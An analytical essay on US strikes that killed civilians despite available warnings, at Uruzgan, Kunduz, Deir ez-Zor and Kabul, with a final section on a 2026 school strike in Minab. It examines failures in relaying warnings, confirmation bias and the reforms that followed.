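The Air Force's own inquiry concluded that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting only position and direction and leaving the commander to interpret them with his knowledge of the area. That division of labour is fair if the commander also gets the analysts' interpretation, but this commander did not. At 0735 the pilot told his crew that the other explanation was "the locals trying to get away", then said he didn't think so.

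### What the commander believed

By the time he approved the attack, the commander was convinced that the vehicles were a Taliban convoy completing an encirclement of his team. He had reasons that had nothing to do with the drone:

- At 0744 the team intercepted a call for all fighters to come together.
- Just after 0800 the controller reported intelligence that a northern group was trying to join a force moving up from the south.
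- Women and children were leaving nearby villages, which the commander took as a sign of an impending attack.
- He could hear a distant Afghan checkpoint exchanging fire with insurgents.

All of this made it easy to believe that the people in the three vehicles were hostile, though none of it identified them. The commander thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one helicopter pilot estimated about three hours. According to a member of McHale's team, the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres away when they were first seen and 15 kilometres away when the missiles hit. Holder puts the final distance at 21 kilometres.

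The word "adolescent" was also a weak warning to him because he saw adolescents as potential fighters. He told McHale that the Afghan forces he worked with included fighters as young as 12, and that "if they can carry a gun, they will fight".

### The command post that reached a different answer

Staff at the Kandahar post had the drone video on a large screen and could read the screeners' chat. The captain in charge overnight had been in the job for three weeks. The three more senior officers were asleep. The situation met the criteria for waking them, but he saw no need to. He acknowledged the commander's reports and offered no analysis.

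His replacement arrived at 0735, heard about the weapons and "one or two kids", and saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod. He was unsure whether the rules allowed a strike, so he fetched the post's military lawyer. The lawyer asked for the distance, which was 12.8 kilometres, and advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. The drone crew had revised the child's age upwards after watching the same poor video, but the lawyer reasoned that if an analyst could recognise a child in it, the child must be fairly young.

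The colonel commanding the next headquarters up, at Bagram, concluded the opposite. He believed the vehicles were approaching Khod, and he telephoned at 0820 and made clear that he wanted them attacked. He had not looked at a map, and he admitted to investigators that he had missed the direction marker on the video.

The Kandahar officers nonetheless agreed to send Apache helicopters to stop and search the vehicles, ideally without firing. The commander in Khod did not know about this plan. His satellite equipment was probably off to save its batteries, so to reach him the officers would have had to type a message to the drone crew, the same crew that had softened the screeners' reports. The crew would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on a phone.

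The commander insisted that he had told Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 he was about to clear the attack. McHale's team could not confirm this because the reports available to them stopped at 0650. The day captain said that if such a message had come in after the decision to stop and search, "we would have stopped that".

### The attack and the investigation

At 0846 two Kiowa helicopters attacked the vehicles with missiles and rockets. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The coordinator in Nevada said he had thought the helicopters were sparing the middle vehicle because his crew had reported adolescents in it, but a safety observer told him no.

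The number of dead is still uncertain. Elders from the victims' villages named 23, while Holder writes that the US military's investigators identified 15 or 16. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports "up to 23" dead and 12 injured, and the army made 23 compensation payments for deaths. Stars and Stripes reports that the investigation found 23 dead, all men, while the Afghan cabinet counted 27, including four women and a child. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* says two children died. The injured included three children and a woman.

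McHale found that the attack complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a 2009 directive meant to reduce civilian deaths. He called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that they had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also found that the command posts had failed to give the commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. The posts then waited nearly 12 hours to report civilian casualties, and according to Stars and Stripes, a surgeon treating survivors finally reported them.

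General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, some of them senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. A letter of reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew rather than reprimanding them himself.

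### Weighing the explanations

The drone crew's bias is well documented. They called a truck a "beautiful target", and one of the screeners told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets gets in the way". Bias explains the lead screener's unsent messages well. It is less convincing as a full explanation of how the reports of children were weakened, because the pilot told the controller about the children more than once. According to the Los Angeles Times, McHale found that the crew had led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. That finding is hard to reconcile with the radio record unless adolescents were counted as insurgents.

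Even with a fair-minded crew, some information would have been lost because the pilot had to condense a stream of text, his own view of the screen and his colleagues' remarks into short radio calls. In such a call, "possible" can mean that an analyst is unsure, that the crew disagrees, or that nobody has checked. A listener who doesn't know there was an earlier version can't ask which is meant. No one read the pilot's wording back to the screeners.

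Holder doubts that better relaying would have been enough. On his reading, the controller had settled on a strike at the outset, and everyone then worked to meet the rules' requirements for one, which were weapons, adult men and movement that looked like an attack. Children were an obstacle, so the crew doubted that there were any, and the controller treated them as potential fighters. Holder doesn't claim that anyone knew the passengers were civilians. He also concedes that he is studying a single case, since no other drone operation has become public in comparable detail.

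The controller's question about age is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, because someone who asks whether the children are toddlers presumably thinks the answer could matter. If it could, the change from "children" to "adolescents" did more damage than the word "possible". But even a plain report of two children would have prompted the same question, and the commander might still have ordered the attack.

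The lack of supervision seems the most important failure, because correcting it would probably have prevented the deaths without any change in the crew. The day staff at Kandahar had the same video and many of the same reports, and in less than an hour they chose a search instead of a strike. They asked how far away the vehicles were and whether they posed a threat, questions that the people in Nevada and Khod had largely stopped asking. The day staff described their reasoning after they knew the outcome, which may have made their doubts sound firmer, but several gave consistent accounts of the plan to stop the vehicles.

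### Changes to training and vocabulary

McChrystal ordered harder training scenarios before deployment, a mobile team to train command posts in the field, and retraining on how to report civilian casualties. He also asked the Air Force for guidance on using drones. Pre-deployment training was also to standardise the terms people use under stress, and a 2012 army handbook warned that language like "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without grounds.

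McHale also recommended banning the term "military-age male", because it had come to imply that the men it described were hostile. Senior special forces officers objected, but McChrystal agreed with McHale. The journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that American forces were still using the term.

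## Kunduz, 2015, and Deir ez-Zor, 2016: warnings telephoned in during an attack

The analysts who reported children in Uruzgan worked for the force that carried out the attack, but in the next two cases the warnings came from outsiders. Aid workers in Afghanistan and Russian officers in Syria knew that American-led aircraft were hitting the wrong target. Both groups had a number to call, and someone answered, but the aircraft kept firing for about 18 more minutes in Afghanistan and about half an hour in Syria.

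### A hospital on the no-strike list

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, opened a trauma hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2011. The hospital had been on the US military's no-strike list, its register of places it may not attack, since 28 October 2014. That date comes from U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), from an inquiry led by Major General William Hickman.

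Taliban fighters seized Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day, MSF again emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US Defense Department, the US Army in Kabul and two Afghan ministries. According to MSF's internal review (2015), both American recipients assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates on. Hickman's team counted at least 35 people who received the coordinates by email before the attack.

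The approval procedure for plans to retake the city did not require anyone to consult the list, so staff and lawyers reviewed plans on 29 and 30 September without considering it. One plan named a different hospital, the provincial one, as an objective to secure and hold. The list was also incomplete. MSF had sent the locations of four sites, but three of them did not appear on the list until 23 October, nearly three weeks after the attack.

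### Why the aircrew did not have the list

On the evening of 2 October, American special forces and Afghan troops were defending a police compound in Kunduz after days of fighting. An AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires from one side, took off 69 minutes early to support them. The crew had missed their briefing and had no charts of protected sites.

At 1847, an officer at the special operations air headquarters emailed the hospital's location to the gunship's electronic warfare officer. The email had not arrived when the aircraft's data link failed at 2109. A member of Hickman's team later examined the electronic warfare officer's computer and found that the email had arrived on 4 October, the day after the attack. Nobody at headquarters had checked whether it was received. The crew could still use the radio and made five voice reports that night, so they could have asked for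 the list, and headquarters could have read out the hospital's coordinates.

Afghan forces were planning to clear a building belonging to their intelligence service and gave the American ground force commander its correct coordinates. His controller radioed them to the gunship. The crew had moved to a wider orbit to avoid a missile threat, and at that distance their camera pointed at an open field. About 300 metres away they found a large compound, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the target. The commander could not see the compound, so he asked the Afghans with him, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes.

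A warning also came from inside the aircraft. When the gunship moved directly overhead, a sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and this time the camera showed the right building. He told the crew he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound". The navigator replied "Copy", but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field, without mentioning the second building. The controller then described a walled compound with an arched gate on its north side. The hospital fitted that description, and the crew relied on the description from then on.

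A red cross or red crescent on the hospital roof might have warned the crew without anyone having to relay a message. Two MSF flags lay on the roof, but neither emblem did, and Hickman thought one of these emblems might have prevented the attack. MSF points out that the hospital was one of the few buildings in Kunduz with full electricity that night.

### Coordinates that nobody plotted

At 0207 the electronic warfare officer radioed the target's coordinates, which were the hospital's, to the air headquarters. For more than an hour, only the crew had known them. The officer used the wrong radio procedure. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, nobody acknowledged the message, read the numbers back or plotted them on a map. The gunship opened fire at 0208.

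In a statement reported in Defense One's *Kunduz Investigation Blames Aircrew, SOF Commander, Computers*, General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, said that headquarters had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list but did not realise that the target matched a location on it. Hickman's account suggests that nobody checked the target against the list. Even an immediate check would probably have come too late to prevent the first shots, but one that took five minutes could have ended the attack before MSF's first call.

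### MSF's calls

The gunship fired 211 rounds in about 30 minutes. This timeline combines MSF's phone log with Hickman's reconstruction, in local time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0208 | The gunship opens fire. |
| 0219 | MSF in Kabul calls the US special operations task force at Bagram, which oversees the ground troops. |
| 0220 | MSF calls the Red Cross. |
| 0232 | MSF calls a UN military liaison officer, and its New York office calls the Pentagon. |
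| 0233 | The task force's operations centre learns that the gunship is hitting the hospital. |
| 0237 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital. |
| 0238 | The ground controller radios the crew to cease fire. |
| 0245 | The UN liaison texts MSF that the information has gone through "several channels". |
| 0252 | The task force texts MSF: "I'm sorry to hear that, I still do not know what happened". |

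The first call reached the right headquarters, but the staff there wrongly thought the Afghan troops were heading for a prison in the south of the city, and they had a drone watching the prison. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* adds that, with fighting all around, it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital. MSF's staff could know they were under fire without knowing whose aircraft it was.

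The task force radioed the gunship and got its target coordinates. Two minutes later it asked whether the crew's fire was affecting "the Kunduz Trauma Center to the south", as if the hospital and the target were separate buildings. The crew said no, because all their fire was hitting a T-shaped building and its compound. That building was the hospital, so the crew's honest answer wrongly reassured the task force. An officer then telephoned MSF again to confirm the location. He came back to the operations centre at 0233 and said, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The coordinates matched a hospital already marked on the task force's digital map.

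Even then, the task force telephoned the ground force commander instead of ordering the crew to stop, and the controller radioed the gunship after that call. Hickman found that the firing had continued for eight minutes after the task force first questioned the crew, and that the officers on duty had done too little to stop it.

Holding fire could have been dangerous if troops on the ground needed protection, and the commander believed that insurgents had pinned down an Afghan convoy near the target. But the convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under attack. The crew had been tracking it, so the task force could have asked them about the convoy while they held their fire.

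The calls probably didn't shorten the attack much. U.S. Central Command writes that the ground commander halted the strike at about 0238. But according to Hickman's detailed narrative, the aircraft fired its last round at the hospital a minute before the cease-fire message, and Campbell also said that the aircraft had already stopped. One more round was stuck in an overheated gun. The crew had permission to fire it at the hospital, but after receiving the cease-fire order they shot it into an empty field.

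MSF estimates that the attack lasted about an hour, and some of its staff say an hour and a quarter. At 0256 MSF was still texting the Americans to insist that the strikes stop. The gunship's recordings are better evidence of when it fired, and the people sending the messages were in Kabul and New York and may have received news from the hospital late. If MSF is right, the firing continued for at least 20 minutes after the order to stop.

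Hickman counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF later raised the number of deaths to 42, and MSF (2016) says 14 of the dead were its staff. Central Command repeats the higher figure but notes that nobody has independently verified it.

### A wrong location and a delayed message at Deir ez-Zor

In September 2016, a US-led coalition was bombing the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Syria, while Russia was supporting the Syrian government. The coalition and Russia had set up a telephone hotline to prevent collisions between their aircraft. The American end was in the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, which also controlled its strikes.

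Coalition analysts wrongly labelled a vehicle near the city of Deir ez-Zor as belonging to ISIS, and two days later aircraft attacked a camp it had visited. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who investigated, told reporters that the analysts had concluded the whole camp was ISIS because people there treated the vehicle with deference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. One analyst objected in a chat room that the camp had a tank and so could not belong to ISIS. The objection did not change the decision, and the coalition had not assigned anyone to challenge the identification.

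The Russians could have corrected the mistake. The coalition called them before the attack because it was sending many aircraft into an area where it had not operated before. But the operator told them the target was nine kilometres south of Deir ez-Zor's airfield, when it was nine kilometres south of the city. *US-led Coalition Blames Human Error in Strike on Syria-aligned Forces* (2016) gives the error as three kilometres. World Beyond War's *US strikes on Syrian troops*, a critical account that draws on a summary of the investigation, places the two targets three and six kilometres from the airfield, not nine, so the error was between three and six kilometres. Coe acknowledged, "Had we told them accurately, they would have warned us."

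The attack began on 17 September. A Russian officer called the hotline, but the usual American contact was away, and a colonel answered instead. In Coe's account, the colonel offered to take a message, but the Russian declined and hung up. The Russians then called back and asked to hold for their contact, who came on the line 27 minutes later.

Central Command's spokesman had given the broadcaster VOA a different account a few days after the strike. He called the first conversation "cryptic" and said the Americans "weren't exactly sure what they were saying". His account suggests the caller may have tried to explain and failed, rather than refused to leave a message. Both accounts come from the American side, and the more than 70 people Coe's team interviewed were US and coalition personnel.

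According to VOA, the strikes stopped less than five minutes after the contact took the call. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) describes the halt as immediate and attributes the 27-minute delay to Russian officials waiting for "a familiar U.S. counterpart". That explanation is fair but incomplete, because the coalition was also relying on one person to answer calls that could come during any strike.

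About 15 of the 22 strikes happened during those 27 minutes, according to the report that put the location error at three kilometres. Ynetnews instead gives Coe's estimate as nearly half of more than 30 strikes. The two reports may be counting different things, since the aircraft dropped 34 guided munitions, and 15 is nearly half of 34.

Coe's team could not visit the site, so it relied on aerial video and could confirm only 15 deaths. Pellerin notes in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* that the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported 84. Coe concluded that the dead were probably fighting for the Syrian government.

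### Where the minutes went

| Stage | Kunduz | Deir ez-Zor |
|---|---|---|
| From the first shots to the first call | 11 minutes | Perhaps 25 minutes |
| From the first call until the operations centre understood what was being hit | 14 minutes | About 27 minutes |
| From then until the cease-fire | About 5 minutes | Under 5 minutes |
| Total | About 30 minutes | A little under an hour |

The figure of 25 minutes at Deir ez-Zor is an estimate, made by subtracting the two later stages from the length of the whole attack, which VOA reported as a little under an hour. But Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Russians called as soon as the strike began. If they did, the attack should have lasted little more than half an hour, so one of these accounts must be wrong.

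In both cases, getting the message understood took most of the time after the first call, and stopping the aircraft took much less. At Deir ez-Zor, the operations centre controlled the strike and could halt it as soon as someone there knew whom the bombs were hitting. The colonel who took the first call might have halted it too, but he never received the message in a form he understood. The Russians needed either a contact who was always available or a reason to trust whoever answered.

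MSF's message was clear from the start, but the task force could not connect it to the right strike. To act on it, the person who answered needed a live map showing the gunship's target and the no-strike list, and the authority to make the crew pause. More callers would not have solved this. MSF also contacted the Red Cross, the United Nations, the Pentagon and the Afghan interior ministry, but most of them would have had to relay the warning to the military command in Afghanistan. By the time the UN liaison confirmed that the message had gone through several channels, the shooting had stopped.

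A hotline that can stop an attack could also be misused. The Russians were allied with the Syrian government and might have had reasons to interrupt a legitimate strike. But a short pause to check a call is a much smaller concession than cancelling the mission. A pause would have done little harm to the coalition's mission at Deir ez-Zor, where it was bombing a camp that analysts had watched beforehand, though some of the people there might have escaped. The decision was harder in Kunduz because headquarters thought troops might be relying on the gunship. Even so, a hospital reporting that it is under fire seems reason enough to pause, unless someone can confirm that troops are in immediate danger.

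### Discipline, reforms and the question of independence

General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, announced in April 2016 that 16 service members had been disciplined over Kunduz (Garamone, 2016, *Centcom Commander*). *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (Sisk, 2016) reports that seven received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two had to retrain. The sixteenth, a general, was believed to have been suspended and sent out of Afghanistan. There were no courts-martial. Campbell had concluded that some of those involved broke the law of armed conflict, which includes the duty to suspend a mistaken attack. Votel said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

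By the end of October 2015, the NATO headquarters in Kabul and the special operations command in Afghanistan had added the no-strike list to their process for approving operations. Campbell also approved recommendations for a written targeting procedure that would explain the list, and for backup communications in case a system failed. These measures might have given the crew the hospital's location. None of his five general recommendations covers what to do when someone outside the military calls during a strike.

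Coe did address that problem, recommending that callers on the Russian hotline pass critical information to whoever was available. By the time he briefed reporters, the coalition had changed how it used the line. He also called for a review of how the coalition chose targets and for better information sharing among analysts. He found that the strike had complied with the law, and U.S. Central Command mentions no punishments in its announcement.

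MSF objected that the US military had investigated itself over Kunduz. It wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which was set up under the protocols to the Geneva Conventions. The Commission can investigate only if the parties agree. When MSF (2015) published its review, neither the American nor the Afghan government had consented. According to Sisk, the United States still had not consented by April 2016.

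Central Command stressed that Hickman and his two deputies came from outside Afghanistan and that their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Their report harshly criticizes the American forces and provides much of the evidence against them. But Campbell had appointed Hickman, and Campbell's headquarters was among those that had received the hospital's coordinates. Campbell approved the answers to the specific questions he had set, but rejected many of the broader findings and replaced the original recommendations. He explained that the parts he rejected did not concern the direct cause of the strike. Much of the text of those findings is blacked out in the released report, so outsiders cannot fully check his reasoning.

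## Kabul, 2021: signs of a child minutes before the strike, and the reforms that followed

At Kunduz and Deir ez-Zor, outsiders had to tell the military by telephone what its aircraft were hitting. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a parked car. The military's own video had shown a child about two minutes earlier, but nobody on the strike team noticed. The missile killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a California-based aid group, and nine members of his family. Seven of the dead were children. CIVIC (2021), a group that campaigns for civilians in war, lists a two-year-old, Hayat, among them.

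Two military inquiries followed. U.S. Central Command finished the first within a week and a half but didn't release it. The New York Times sued and obtained 66 partly redacted pages, which Khan (2023) describes in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the second inquiry and presented it in November 2021. He was outside the chain of command and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. His report is classified, so the public knows its contents only from what he told reporters and a one-page fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

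### How a white car became the target

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, where US forces were evacuating people after the Taliban takeover. General Frank McKenzie, who headed Central Command, said in a briefing that leaders at the airport and in the strike cell (the team running the drones) received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of the reports conflicted, but according to many of them, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, would use a white Toyota Corolla.

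Up to six drones were watching a compound that the military associated with ISIS-K. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there, two men got out, and someone handed them a bag. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours.

Said found that the strike team had then fallen into confirmation bias, a tendency to notice and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* compare the team's readings with what reporters and the military later learned:

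| What the team saw | How the team read it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops at a building | A visit to an ISIS-K compound | Ahmadi was calling at his boss's home |
| A man collects a black bag | Possible explosives, because the airport bomber had carried a similar bag | It held the boss's laptop |
| Men load containers into the boot | More explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
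| The car follows an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid cameras | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work |
| A man approaches the car in a courtyard | A fellow plotter | He was Ahmadi's cousin |
| A large fireball follows the missile | Proof of a bomb in the car | A propane tank caught fire |

Some coincidences made the mistake easier to make. At 11:19 the men unloaded bags and jugs, and at about the same time the team received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. In The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, Said described how the suspicion grew: "It starts to build on itself".

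Treating ordinary behavior as evidence of an attack can greatly inflate the estimated threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a white Corolla seen at the compound has a 1% chance of belonging to an attacker. The team then sees four ordinary things, such as the driver carrying a bag or a jug, and judges each three times as likely if the driver is an attacker. Together, these judgments raise the odds from 1:99 to 81:99, a probability of 45%. But if innocent drivers in Kabul do these things just as often as attackers, the probability should still be 1%. Watching for longer doesn't help a team that makes this error, because it keeps counting more ordinary behavior as evidence.

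Said thought the original intelligence was sound but that the team had wrongly connected it to "that house, and that car", according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. Whether ISIS-K used the house is still disputed. McKenzie insisted that it had, and that it fired rockets from there the next day. According to Khan, the investigation placed the rocket attack about 200 metres away, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. So the warning about a white Toyota may well have been right, and the team spent the day watching the wrong one. Just Security points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan, which makes it a poor way to identify an attacker.

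An interviewee told the investigators that, by the time the car reached its last stop, new reports indicated that ISIS-K had postponed its attack until the next day. This could have slowed the team down, but they were worried about losing the car and went ahead.

### The last minutes

The strike cell was in Qatar. Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, approved the strike. At 4:51 p.m., the Corolla backed into a walled courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. McKenzie said the team fired then because the car could have reached the airport quickly from there, and because hitting it while it was stationary was supposed to reduce the risk to civilians. The team also expected the walls to shield people in the street. The team reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it.

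Four families lived around the courtyard. Relatives told the Times that children had run out to greet Ahmadi and that one had climbed into the car.

This timeline combines the drone footage with Said's statements and the investigation records. Savage and colleagues estimated the launch time from a shudder in one drone's camera.

| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes 30 seconds before | A short figure in white appears beside a taller one in the courtyard as the car backs in. |
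| 70 seconds before | A laser range finder appears briefly on the screen. |
| 30 seconds before | The range finder returns and stays on. Four adults and two children are visible at about this time. |
| 21 seconds before | The drone probably launches its missile. |
| 0 (4:53 p.m.) | The missile hits the car. |
| Within 20 minutes after | Members of the strike team learn that analysts have seen possible civilian casualties. |
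| 2 to 3 hours after | Analysts who have gone through the footage frame by frame conclude that three children are dead. An officer tells Donahue and Rear Admiral Peter Vasely, another top commander in Kabul. |

The accounts of the first sign of a child agree closely. Said put it two minutes before launch, and the short figure appears in the footage about two minutes and nine seconds before the estimated launch. The evidence for the two children is weaker. Just Security reports that Said told the Times they were visible nine seconds before launch, and the table converts that to time before impact.

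Footage that shows a child is a much weaker warning than a report of one. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Said stressed that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for it. The footage partly supports him, because the drones filmed from overhead, which made heights hard to judge, and the camera with the better view into the courtyard had the lower resolution.

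But his remark also suggests assigning someone to look for children. Just Security asks why the cell had no trained person doing this, given that critics had complained about children's deaths in such strikes for two decades. Nobody can say how likely that person would have been to notice a child. Said's investigators already knew that children had died there, and they had weeks to study the video. A fairer test would be to show the clip once, at normal speed, to analysts who don't know the outcome.

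Somebody already watching the screen in Kabul had about two minutes to warn colleagues before the launch. That may have been enough time because, unlike the callers at Kunduz, they would only have had to say "possible child, hold" to the people they were working with.

After the strike, the warning reached senior officers much sooner than it reached the public. Six of the nine witnesses whose statements Khan describes said they learned immediately afterwards that civilians had been in the area and might be dead. Central Command announced later that day that it was assessing possible civilian casualties but had "no indications at this time". In its next statement, it suggested that further explosions might have killed civilians but did not mention the three children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted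 its mistake on 17 September, a week after the Times published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

Said found no sign that officials had distorted the facts. McKenzie explained that his command had known from the start that the strike might have killed civilians, but still believed the car was a proper target. The belief that had shaped how the video was read thus also led officials to see the reported civilian deaths as collateral damage from a successful strike.

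### The reported CIA warning

The CIA may have sent a separate warning. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, a CNN report by Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, cites three unnamed sources who said the agency sent an urgent message that civilians were probably in the area and children might be inside the car. They said the message came just after the launch, seconds before the missile hit.

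The CIA declined to comment, and Central Command did not answer CNN's questions. The military's investigation does mention a surveillance drone outside military control that was following the same car, but not what it observed. The Times confirmed that the CIA operated this drone and that it had observed children moments before impact. According to Just Security, Said also appeared to confirm the reports, in vague terms because of classification. So it is fairly well established that the CIA was watching and saw children. The evidence that it sent a warning, and of when, comes mainly from CNN's sources.

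CNN could not establish whether the military had told the CIA it was about to fire. If the military had not, the CIA's analysts could not have known that they had only seconds to speak up. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, told CNN that something would be "really wrong" if analysts who were asked to look for reasons not to fire could not know that a launch was coming.

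### What Said recommended

Said made three recommendations:

- **Countering confirmation bias.** Strike cells should have procedures that make them test their interpretation of what they see.
- **Sharing the full picture during execution.** Everyone supporting a strike should know more about the overall mission while it is under way. In Kabul, the teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
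- **Reviewing how strike cells look for civilians.** Commanders should re-examine the checks made before a launch, since the cell's count of the people in the courtyard was wrong.

The second recommendation would help with a late warning like the one attributed to the CIA, provided that observers and the cell share information in both directions. Observers need to know what the cell believes and when it plans to fire so that they can tell which of their observations matter. In the Associated Press' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), a defence official who spoke anonymously said better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

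For the third, Larry Lewis, a researcher who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, suggests that a team step back before firing and ask whether anything has changed. In an interview with Schifrin and Rogin, in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, he said that civilians had been just outside the camera's frame in Kabul. A camera that follows a car for eight hours stays centered on the car, so it is poorly suited to finding out who lives in the house.

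Said limited his recommendations to hurried defensive strikes in cities. He contrasted Kabul with the usual counterterrorism strike, for which analysts spend days or longer building a "pattern of life", a record of a target's routine and contacts. For the Kabul strike they had only hours and no sources left on the ground, as Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) explains. Just Security considers the scope of his recommendations too narrow, because slower strikes rely on the same methods of identifying targets. Lewis agrees, and says he has seen the same patterns repeatedly in the thousands of strikes he has analysed, including at Uruzgan in 2010.

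No one was punished. In December 2021 the Pentagon's spokesman blamed a breakdown in "process and execution and procedure" rather than negligence or poor leadership. Lewis calls it negligence, but he would hold senior leaders responsible for a faulty system before blaming the people who fired.

### How a designated challenger would work

To counter confirmation bias, Said proposed placing someone in the strike cell to argue against its conclusions, which the military calls a red team. The challenger watches the same video and reads the same reports, but must explain them as if the target were innocent. Said imagined the challenger telling colleagues that the activity could be hostile but "could also be very benign".

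The Corolla spent nearly two hours of the morning at one compound in Kabul and returned there in the afternoon. The strike cell didn't know that the compound contained the office of Ahmadi's employer, Nutrition & Education International. A challenger could have asked what the building was. With no sources left on the ground, staff would have had to look for the answer in maps and records of aid groups' offices. When the men loaded containers, the challenger could have asked how many other cars in Kabul were carrying containers that day. Such questions would have tested whether the factor of three in the calculation above was justified for each new observation.

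The obvious objection is that a challenger takes time. Said himself acknowledged that people facing an imminent threat "don't have the luxury of time" (quoted in Lambert, 2021, *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). If the Corolla had been carrying a bomb, a long argument at 4:52 might have let it reach a crowded airport. Staff are also scarce, and the cell was following several vehicles and many threats at once.

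This objection is persuasive for the last two minutes but rather weak for the eight hours before them. McKenzie said the attack "was not a rushed strike". Most of the useful questions were about the morning, and a challenger could have pursued them while the drones followed the car. Once the car was in the courtyard, the only question left would have been whether anyone could see civilians.

Getting the rest of the team to listen is harder. At Deir ez-Zor, an analyst's objection did not stop the strike. A challenger with no more authority than that analyst might achieve little, and one who objects to every strike will soon sound like a monitor that constantly raises false alarms. It would help if the commander had to answer the challenger's open questions before approving a launch. Commanders were still working out how to fit such a discussion into fast strikes when Said presented his findings.

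### The 2022 plan and the 2023 instruction

Unlike Said's recommendations, the Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 covered US military operations generally. The Pentagon told the Times that the plan drew on lessons from Kabul. In December 2023 the department issued Instruction 3000.17, which made civilian harm mitigation and response standing policy and assigned continuing responsibilities for it.

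The plan created several channels for information about civilians, for use at different stages of an operation:

- **Before and during an operation**, civilian environment teams were to advise commanders on how military action would affect the people and infrastructure around it. The teams were to combine intelligence staff with engineers and specialists in local populations and cities.
- **When a commander is choosing a target**, a new system was to reduce the risk of confirmation bias and mistaken identity. Khan reports that it included training on cognitive bias.
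- **After a strike**, civilian harm assessment cells were to examine reports of deaths and injuries for the command.

The first of these would have helped in Kabul if the team had already mapped the offices of aid groups, or if the strike cell had asked it about the compound during the day. It would have been less likely to help with the courtyard, which belonged to an ordinary family home that no register of protected sites would list. Only someone watching the video could have warned about the children there. An assessment cell could not have saved the family, but it might have provided a formal way to get the finding about three dead children into the Pentagon's account of the strike.

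There is little public evidence that the reforms prevented deaths. The Pentagon was still developing the policy in January 2023, and it cut the civilian harm mitigation teams soon after they started work. The best testimony for the reforms comes from Central Command's leaders, who warned against cutting their team. Their opinion deserves weight because they had worked with the team, but it is a prediction rather than a measured result.

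Comparing civilian deaths before and after 2022 would not show whether the reforms worked. There were fewer strikes of this kind because American forces had left Afghanistan, and better assessment cells would tend to find deaths that earlier reviews had missed. Lewis's experience offers some indirect evidence. He followed one special operations unit for years and saw it take great care with civilians in some periods and much less in others. He attributed the difference to whether its commanders had made clear that protecting civilians was important.

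## Minab, 2026: an analyst's note and database warnings that did not stop a strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American target records still listed the building as part of the neighboring base of the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images had shown signs of a mistake for about ten years, whereas in Kabul the sign appeared on screen about two minutes before the launch.

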